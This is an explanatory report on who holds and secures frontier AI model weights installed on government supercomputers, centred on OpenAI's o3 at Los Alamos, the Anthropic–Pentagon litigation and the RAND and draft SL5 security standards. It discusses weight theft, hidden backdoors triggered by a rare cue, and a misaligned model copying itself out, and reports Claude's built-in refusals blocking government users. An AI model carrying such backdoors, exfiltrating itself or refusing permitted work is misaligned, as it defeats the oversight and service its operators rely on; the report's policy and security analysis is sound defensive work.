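# Custody of Frontier AI Model Weights on Government Supercomputers

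## What was installed on Venado and what custody involves

In May 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delivered a copy of the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an article for the news site Vox, Keating (2026) describes a company representative arriving with armed security and carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory installed the weights on Venado, a supercomputer that now runs on a classified network and serves researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories.

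Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. RAND, a US policy research organization, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. Developers spend heavily on computing time to find good values for the weights, but anyone who then has a readable copy and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's approval.

Custody means physical and technical charge of the weights, as distinct from owning the rights to them. OpenAI trained o3 and owns the rights. Los Alamos is the host, the organization whose machines hold and run the weights, so it has custody of the copy on Venado. Custody starts with the delivery and includes protecting the machine, vetting the people who run it, monitoring what leaves it, and eventually destroying every copy.

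### From agreement to launch

Venado was about a year old when the briefcases arrived. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the chipmaker Nvidia built it, and the laboratory inaugurated it in April 2024. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease and the energy grid.

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's latest "o-series" models on Venado. These reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The laboratory also said it would move Venado to a secure, classified network. OpenAI left the choice of model open, promising "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025).

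By early May the network move was under way. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, the associate director for simulation and computation, said the laboratory had always planned the move and that it had happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast. OpenAI made its delivery the same month. On August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for national security research, such as studies of how plutonium ages.

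The accounts disagree about when Venado changed networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in its August announcement that the move happened "earlier this year". Keating dates it to August and writes that researchers used the newly installed model for a wide range of science before the machine switched to weapons work. The laboratory's June newsletter still described the move as in the future, but it repeated the January announcement word for word, so it is weak evidence. The safest reading is that the move had started by May 8 and was finished by August 28. It may have happened in stages, with the cabling changed in spring and classified work allowed only in August, though nobody has said so publicly.

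If Keating is right about the date, the o3 weights spent up to three months on a machine that had not yet joined the classified network, and it is unknown how they were protected during that time. If the laboratory finished the move in May, the weights may have gone directly onto the classified network.

### Why the weights had to travel

Most customers of an AI company never have access to the model's weights. They send questions to a data center that the company owns or rents, and receive answers back. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again. The processors read the weights at each step, so the machine that does the inference must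 hold the weights in a form its processors can use.

Laboratory staff cannot send weapons research questions to a company's ordinary servers, because the questions themselves may contain nuclear secrets. The model therefore has to run where the data is kept.

Venado is also air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside and data enters or leaves only by controlled transfer. Keating describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no link to the wider internet. The air gap prevents both foreign hackers and OpenAI from reaching the weights over the internet. OpenAI cannot update the model, read the usage logs or switch the model off from California, though it can do all of this with its own service.

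A classified network connects computers that the government has approved for secret information, and it can be large. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in Albuquerque share Venado with those at Los Alamos, so the network that carries their questions presumably extends well beyond the room that houses the machine, over protected links that the laboratories have not described. "Air-gapped" means that the whole network, including its terminals at several sites, is separate from public ones.

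### The parties

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos. A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory under contract, so the people who look after Venado from day to day are presumably contractor employees, not civil servants.

OpenAI kept a role after the delivery. In its January 2025 statement, it said it would selectively review use cases in the nuclear security program and that researchers with security clearances would consult on AI safety. OpenAI did not say whether those researchers would have any access to the machine.

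Microsoft's role is the least clear. OpenAI named it as a partner in the deployment and as its preferred supplier of computing infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) also describes the two companies as deploying the model together. Neither account explains what Microsoft did. It might have supplied engineers, the software that serves the model to users, or only its consent as OpenAI's cloud partner. These possibilities have very different implications for custody, since an engineer who sets up the serving software may handle the weights directly.

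Users at the three laboratories reach the model from their desktop computers through what Keating describes as essentially an ordinary chat window. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told him that demand was overwhelming from the start. These users send text and get text back, so they do not need access to the file of weights. Only the far smaller group that installs the model, maintains the machine and manages its storage needs that access.

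### Why a briefcase is enough

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A terabyte fits on a solid-state drive small enough for a shirt pocket. Storing each parameter in two bytes, which is common, doubles the figure, and compressing each to half a byte halves it. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3, so the terabyte is an illustrative figure rather than an estimate. But even a model many times larger could fit on a briefcase full of drives.

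The file is tiny compared with Venado's memory. The machine has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor of the kind that runs AI models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) lists 96 gigabytes of memory for the Hopper graphics processor in a comparison of chip generations. At that size, the 2,560 graphics processors have about 246 terabytes in total, and the illustrative model would take up 0.4% of it. Eleven chips could hold the model, but in practice it would need somewhat more because each conversation also uses working memory.

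Venado therefore has room for more than 200 copies of such a model. A host with many users would normally load several copies at once to meet demand, and would also keep a master copy in storage and any backups. The number of copies Los Alamos keeps is not public. The weights arrived in May 2025 as a single guarded object, but they have probably since been copied to different parts of the machine, and custody has to cover every copy.

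The weights' small size also makes them easy to steal. A ten-gigabit network link can transfer a terabyte in under 15 minutes, and an ordinary one-gigabit office link can do it in a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Guards and fences help against someone who walks in to steal a drive, but much less against an administrator who already has permission to read the file.

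### Three kinds of host

A government that wants to use a commercial model on secret data can choose where to host the model, and that choice determines who has custody of its weights.

Venado is government-owned. The developer gives the laboratory a copy of the model weights, and the laboratory's staff or contractors run it on site. The developer's practical control over the copy is then at its weakest and depends largely on the contract and the laboratory's good faith.

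A government can also use a commercial cloud region cleared for classified information, where a technology company runs the machines in government-accredited buildings with cleared staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud for US intelligence and defense customers inside data centers with SCIF accreditation. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a space that meets the government's rules for handling intelligence secrets. Weights in such a region are inside a classified boundary, but the cloud company controls the hardware, and the government customer may never get access to the weights file.

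The last option is a company data center, which the developer owns or rents for its regular business. The weights stay with the developer and its suppliers, and the government is one customer among many. Most national laboratory scientists use OpenAI's models this way. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers, and $3 million toward two scientific campaigns that will use its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. OpenAI can do both without handing over its weights. A company data center can't be used for weapons data unless the developer builds a separate classified service, which would amount to the cleared cloud region described above.

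### Venado and its successors in late 2026

The last model publicly named on Venado is o3, which Los Alamos identified in its August 2025 announcement. NNSA (2025) referred at the time to "o-series reasoning models". OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, refers only to "advanced reasoning models", and the company used the same phrase in July 2026. The plural may mean that OpenAI has delivered a second model, or it may be loose wording. It is unknown whether o3 still runs on Venado at the end of 2026.

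In October 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two larger machines, Mission and Vision, both from HPE and Nvidia. Mission will do only classified work and will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for weapons simulation. Vision will be available for unclassified research and will build on Venado's work in open science. It will fill a gap, because moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of scientific projects, as Keating learned at the laboratory.

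Keating expected both machines in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The only hardware due in the summer of 2026 was a first server for a test bed, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

Starlight is the part of Mission most relevant to the custody of weights, because Los Alamos National Laboratory designed it for inference with frontier models, the most capable of their time. It links 72 of Nvidia's Rubin processors so that they can share memory. The laboratory lists 280 gigabytes of memory for each processor, or about 20 terabytes for a group of 72. Four processors could hold the one-terabyte model that needs eleven chips on Venado. The laboratory's timeline put Starlight's delivery in November 2026, but there is no public report yet that it has arrived.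 The two other parts of Mission, Ranger for simulation and Sandstone for simulation and AI training, should follow in September 2027, and classified production work should begin in March 2028.

Los Alamos has not said whose models Starlight will run. Both planned machines will be able to serve several user groups and workloads at once, so a developer's weights may share hardware with unrelated projects. If a developer supplied weights for Vision, they would be stored on a government machine used for unclassified work, without the classified network that protects the copy on Venado.

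It is unclear whether any other government has installed a commercial model on its own classified supercomputer. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, called Venado the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource of its kind. His statement covers only OpenAI's products, so it does not rule out an earlier or parallel installation of another developer's model elsewhere, and a government that had arranged one might well not disclose it.

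### What is not public

OpenAI, NNSA and Los Alamos have released little about how they handle the weights. Among the things an outsider would need to know in order to judge their custody, and does not, are:

- the contract, including any terms on control of the weights after delivery
- how many drives the briefcases held, whether OpenAI had encrypted them, and what became of them after the installation
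- how the laboratory checked the files on arrival
- the classification level of Venado's network, and the route by which users at Livermore and Sandia reach the model
- how many people have administrator access to the parts of the machine that hold the weights, and whether any of them work for OpenAI, Microsoft or HPE
- who reads the logs of what users ask and what the model answers
- whether a newer model has replaced o3 and, if so, whether anyone has deleted the old weights.

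## Settling who controls the weights after delivery

After the delivery in May 2025, Los Alamos had a copy of o3 and OpenAI still owned the rights to it. That doesn't settle who can switch the model off, who can retrain it and who can rule out a use. People call all of these powers "control". In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Pentagon fought in two courts over which of these powers a developer keeps once its model is inside a military network.

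### Five powers

Control over delivered weights can mean any of five powers:

- Owning the rights means deciding who may copy, use or sell the model, and being able to sue anyone who does so without permission.
- Holding the media means having the drives and memory that contain readable copies.
- Running the model includes being able to stop it.
- Changing the model means retraining the weights or replacing them with a newer version.
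- Setting permitted uses means deciding what users may ask of the model and for what purpose.

Whoever holds the storage media can physically exercise most other forms of control over the weights. A laboratory with a readable copy and a machine like Venado can start the model, stop it or retrain it on the laboratory's own data. A contract can forbid any of these actions, but it is effective only if people comply with it.

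The developer keeps some influence after delivery because it decides during training which requests the model will refuse. Anthropic, for example, has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, as Judge Gregory Katsas recounts in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A restriction trained into the weights stays in them on any host. A nuclear weapons laboratory would presumably want a model without the restriction on nuclear weapons. It is unknown whether OpenAI changed o3's refusals before delivering the model to Los Alamos, or whether the laboratory has changed them since.

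The table shows who holds each power for each kind of host. Venado entries marked "inferred" are based on the air gap or ordinary practice, not on a published statement.

| Power | Government-owned machine (Venado) | Cleared commercial cloud | Company data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the rights | OpenAI | Developer | Developer |
| Holding the media | Los Alamos; day to day, the staff of its contractor Triad (inferred) | Cloud company | Developer or its cloud supplier |
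| Running or stopping the model | Los Alamos (inferred) | Cloud company, on the government customer's orders | Developer |
| Changing the model | OpenAI trains new versions; Los Alamos decides whether to install them and could retrain its own copy (all inferred) | Developer trains new versions; cloud company and customer decide whether to install them | Developer |
| Setting permitted uses | OpenAI reviews some use cases; NNSA and Los Alamos decide the rest (inferred) | Developer by contract, customer in practice | Developer, which can also block requests and close accounts |

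The inference about stopping the model is the safest, since OpenAI has no network link through which to send a command. The entry on permitted uses is the least certain, because a right to review use cases may not include a right to refuse them.

### What OpenAI has published about the terms

In its January 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it had signed an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories" but did not name a signatory. The government owns Los Alamos and Triad runs it, so the other party could be Triad, NNSA or the Energy Department as a whole. Which one it is affects who is liable to OpenAI if a copy of the weights goes missing, and whether the agreement survives a change of contractor.

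OpenAI did not explain whether the laboratory has to wait for the promised review of use cases, whether OpenAI can reject a use, or what happens if the laboratory goes ahead anyway. Because of the air gap, OpenAI can review only the use cases that the laboratory brings to it or that its own cleared staff learn about. It is also unclear whether Microsoft is a party to the license or only a supplier to one of the parties.

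### What the law would settle if the terms are silent

A software license is the owner's permission to use a program on stated conditions. If the license between OpenAI and the laboratory omits a point, a court would ask what they must have intended. OpenAI delivered o3 to a weapons laboratory for national security research, so it would struggle to argue that it had not allowed such research. It is much harder to tell from the delivery alone whether OpenAI also allowed the laboratory to retrain the weights or copy them to another machine such as Mission.

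Federal agencies normally buy commercial software under the vendor's standard license, minus any terms that conflict with federal law. But OpenAI does not normally hand over the weights of its leading models, so there is no standard license for a delivered copy.

Government contracts also contain data-rights clauses, which define what the government may do with software and technical data. The government usually gets broad rights in what it paid to develop and narrow rights in what a company developed with its own money. OpenAI trained o3 as a commercial product, so the government probably has few rights in it beyond the license.

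Retraining a model after delivery makes it harder to settle who controls the weights. The Energy Department's contracts with the companies that run its laboratories generally give the government ownership of data and software first produced under those contracts. If Los Alamos retrained o3 on weapons data, the new weights would be partly OpenAI's work and partly the laboratory's, and each side could cite a rule that supports its claim. The new weights would probably also be classified, so OpenAI could not simply take them back.

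Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Defense Department needs intellectual property rights from its contractors before it can modify and upgrade AI systems. The department needs to adapt the systems to new threats and ensure that new training data does not harm their performance. The article calls the department's strategy for acquiring those rights conflicted.

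Trade-secret law protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It probably fits weights better than copyright, since copyright normally requires a human author and a training process produces the weights. Armed guards and locked cases are good evidence of reasonable steps. A written duty of confidentiality would be better, because an owner who gives a secret to someone with no duty to keep it can lose the protection.

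The federal trade-secret statute would let OpenAI sue a thief, but it exempts lawful activity by government bodies. A separate criminal statute punishes federal officers and employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization, but it may not cover Triad's employees.

Even a strong claim against the government would probably win the company only compensation. When the government infringes a copyright, or a contractor does so with its authorization, the owner's remedy is to sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. A company can also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment if the government takes its trade secrets. Neither suit would make Los Alamos stop running the model. So if the agreement doesn't address control of the weights, the law protects OpenAI's ownership reasonably well but leaves the laboratory free to decide what happens on the machine.

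### The claim that Anthropic could reach deployed models

The best-documented dispute over these powers concerns Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users. The Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

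In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and the company refused. On March 3 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a vendor from sensitive systems. He relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated the day before. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden backdoors and "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

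Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also accused an Anthropic executive of questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

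If Michael was right about access, Anthropic had kept the power to stop and change the model after delivery. In sworn declarations, the company said its role was limited to providing the model to the department or a prime contractor, after which it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users typed. It said the weights were static, so they could not drift, and that it could not patch them like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

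The same evidence showed that the usage policy could do little by itself. Lin described it as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the company could not have seen it directly or blocked it through the policy. It could have complained, sued or ended the contract, but only after learning of the misuse some other way.

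On August 27, 2026, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment. She also found nothing in the record to explain, even at a high level, how a backdoor would work.

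"Undisputedly" means that the government produced no evidence to the contrary, not that an independent engineer inspected the systems. But the department and its contractors held the deployed models, had a strong motive to find a backdoor, and had more than five months to look for one. Their failure to produce any evidence makes Anthropic's account very credible.

### The risk of a poisoned update

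By the summary judgment briefing, the government had changed its argument. Its lawyers now warned that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery so that it followed the company's own moral and policy views. On this theory, the danger comes with the next delivery, when the department would install the altered version without knowing.

This is a much better argument than the one about a remote switch. A developer shapes the behavior of every version it trains, and nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing before installation helps, but testers can try only a sample of situations, and a model could behave normally in all of them but differently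 in response to a rare cue.

A host can avoid the risk by keeping the version it already has, but then its model falls behind. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The government could also point to past refusals. According to the D.C. Circuit, built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem after learning of it. The incident is good evidence that a developer's training choices can hinder government users, but it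 is not evidence of sabotage.

Lin rejected the new argument for several reasons. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it didn't trust the company. If Anthropic could poison a model whatever the contract said, the danger would have remained even if the company had accepted the department's terms in February.

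The department's conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage, either. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its newer Mythos model.

Lin's objections weaken the case for singling out Anthropic, but the risk remains wherever a host depends on a developer for the next version, as Los Alamos does on OpenAI. The host can protect itself by refusing to install any version it does not trust.

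### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The law in Lin's case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or "deny" its function, among other things. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review decisions under the 2018 act.

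On September 25, 2026, that court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, interpreted "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, so openly training restrictions into a model could qualify. He wrote that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered Anthropic's denial of a kill switch with the point about new versions. The majority did not contradict the company's evidence about models already in place.

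The two courts are closer on the technology than their verdicts suggest, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the majority found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. The majority also deferred heavily to the executive, writing that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

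Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as aimed at subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) shares her worry, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses transparent license terms with hostile conduct. CCIA is not neutral, since it had joined a brief on Anthropic's side. But developers have reason to worry if the government can treat a restriction they disclosed and negotiated as manipulation.

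Neither ruling is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant it. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

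In California, the government had already appealed Lin's March 26 order, which blocked the designation while the case went on. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August decision too. The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in effect for now.

### "All lawful uses" and the Defense Production Act

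The argument about access grew out of a dispute over permitted uses. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, only if the company removed all its usage restrictions and accepted a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to every department contract for AI services.

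Under such a term, the developer has no contractual say over lawful uses. Its remaining influence is in training, which helps explain why the government next became suspicious of how the developer trains its models.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritize defense orders, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security a few days before labeling it a threat.

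The department went ahead with the designation, so neither court had to decide how far the act reaches. An order to deliver an existing model without usage terms would be closer to the act's traditional use. An order to train a new model without certain refusals would force a company to make a different product, and is probably harder to defend. A host that already has the weights can run its copy without the developer's agreement, so it would need the act mainly to obtain the next version.

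None of this directly binds OpenAI at Los Alamos, because its agreement there is a year older than Hegseth's order and NNSA belongs to the Energy Department. But the pressure could spread. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement at the Pentagon would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If NNSA adopted an "all lawful uses" term, OpenAI could still advise on use cases but could no longer refuse a lawful one. It is unknown whether NNSA has asked for such a term.

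### How far the findings apply to Venado

Lin's finding on access concerns Claude Gov on Pentagon systems, where cloud providers and contractors stand between the developer and the user. Part of it easily extends to o3 on Venado. Weights are static on any machine, so a copy of o3 cannot drift or update itself. Venado also has no outside connection for OpenAI to use, which makes remote interference even less plausible there than in a cloud.

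The comparison is weaker for staff access. Anthropic could swear that its role was limited to providing the model, but OpenAI promised a continuing role for its cleared researchers, and Microsoft took some part in the deployment. If an OpenAI or Microsoft employee can log in to Venado on site, that person may have the access that Anthropic denied having. As far as the public record shows, no court has questioned OpenAI or Los Alamos about this under oath.

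The legal rules differ too. Section 3252 and Hegseth's contract order apply to the Department of War, while the 2018 act lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier. The secretary of energy could presumably use the act against a developer whose model runs at a weapons laboratory.

NNSA has already shown how quickly it can drop a vendor. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within days NNSA told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. It did not need to show that Anthropic had broken a contract or tampered with a model.

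Disputes over use would also be harder to bring to court. Anthropic and the department argued largely in public, over emails and policy documents. A dispute about what researchers asked o3 to do with plutonium data would involve classified evidence that most of OpenAI's staff could not see.

### Clauses a custody agreement needs

A custody agreement for a machine like Venado should settle at least these points:

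- Parties. The agreement should name everyone with a role, including the laboratory contractor and any cloud partner, and should bind whichever contractor runs the laboratory next.
- Copies and derivatives. It should cover every copy, compressed version and retrained version of the weights, and assign an owner to each.
- Location. It should list the machines that may hold the weights, and require the developer's consent before the host moves them to a successor.
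- Access by outsiders. It should list any developer or supplier staff who may work on the machine, and state who supervises them.
- Stopping. It should specify who can order a halt, on what grounds and how fast. On an air-gapped machine the developer cannot send the command, so the host has to promise to carry it out.
- Changing. It should state whether the host may retrain the model or remove its refusals. The developer should disclose the restrictions it has trained into each new version, and the host should be free to reject that version and keep the old one for a fixed period.
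- Permitted uses. It should define them and name the person who decides doubtful cases. The idea of calling Anthropic in real time went down badly with the Pentagon, so urgent cases probably need a decision by a government official, with the developer's review afterwards.
- Reporting. It should state what the host tells the developer about the number of copies, security breaches and broad types of use, since the detailed records will stay inside the classified network.
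- Ending. It should set a deadline for removing the model when the agreement ends and the proof of deletion that the developer receives. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.
- Disputes. It should choose a forum that can hear classified evidence, and give the developer a remedy besides money, such as the right to withhold new versions. That right would carry real weight, because the next version is the one thing the host cannot copy from its own machine.

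## Setting the security standard the host must meet

If a custody agreement obliges the host to keep the weights safe, someone must decide how secure they need to be and against which attackers. For a machine like Venado, the two sources of guidance are a draft standard that security specialists wrote for AI companies and the rules that govern every classified computer in the Energy Department. Neither was written for a commercial model on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

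### Who would want the weights

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists three threats to America's strategic AI assets: theft, malicious modification and sabotage.

Theft has received the most attention. A stolen model is cheap to run, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or word fragments) by RAND's 2024 estimate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind the model. Those techniques are valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

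OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and its weights become less valuable to a thief as newer models overtake it. But if Los Alamos has retrained o3 on weapons data, that version might reproduce some of the data in its answers, so a thief could also get nuclear secrets. The standard has to be strict enough for the most sensitive model the host will ever hold, including whatever replaces o3.

An attacker who altered the weights could make the model give subtly wrong answers, for example about how plutonium ages, and researchers might not notice for a long time. Disabling the model would probably do less harm, because staff would notice at once and could reload a master copy. But the spare copies that make recovery easy also give a thief more places to steal the weights from. RAND counts extra, less secure copies among the ways to steal weights, and warns that they can defeat an otherwise comprehensive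 defense.

The most dangerous attackers are foreign intelligence services. They presumably target Los Alamos already for its weapons work, and the weights give them another reason to break in. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from government, industry and elsewhere to rank what AI security needs most. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

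### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level specifies the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centers |
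| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

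Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps data encrypted except inside a trusted part of the processor, out of reach of the machine's administrators.

RAND built the scale from 38 ways of stealing weights and interviews with 32 experts. It judged eight of the methods likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and these explain much of the jump from SL3 to SL4. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed profoundly about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

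The scale fits Venado in that RAND designed it to cover deployments where a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. But it deals only with theft, so a host could meet every item on the SL5 list and still have given little thought to an attacker who wants to change the weights.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to write detailed requirements for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary version 0.1, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The contributors they thank include the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, though being listed does not mean endorsement. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed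 that most leading companies were only between SL2 and SL3.

Version 0.1 covers only what an organization must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls. Many other controls would also apply.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The budget is large even for a government, since the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to all its cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND. The draft is meant to protect the secrecy, integrity and availability of the weights, so it is broader than RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues also recognize that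 a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, but the draft has no measures specific to that yet.

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped. It can still cover several sites, including offices far from the data center, if encrypted links join them and every site follows the same rules. Venado looks like a good match on this point, because one closed network serves three laboratories.

**Weight enclaves.** Inside that network, the draft puts every system with direct access to the weights into a smaller isolated zone called a weight enclave. Training and inference happen there, and other systems on the network can only send requests in and get answers out. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to make removing the weights impractical even after a break-in. Only code that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed can run in the enclave, and nobody may write and run code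 there interactively.

The code rule would be awkward for a supercomputer, because scientists use such machines to run their own programs and change those programs often. To comply, Los Alamos would have to reserve part of Venado for the model and keep researchers' code off it. It is unknown whether the laboratory has done so.

**Each enclave must sit in a single building**, so a second copy of the model in another building would need its own enclave. No network may connect two enclaves directly, and anything too large for the outgoing limit must be moved on encrypted drives. This could be crippling for a company that trains one model across several data centers. It would affect Los Alamos much less, because its users at Livermore and Sandia exchange only text with the model.

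The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the government's standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Entrances must have two interlocking doors to prevent anyone from following another person in. If material is kept outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. All equipment must be wired, and wireless devices are not allowed.

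The draft also requires measures to guard against spying through the faint radio and power-line signals that computers emit, which the government covers under the name TEMPEST. Racks that process weights need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

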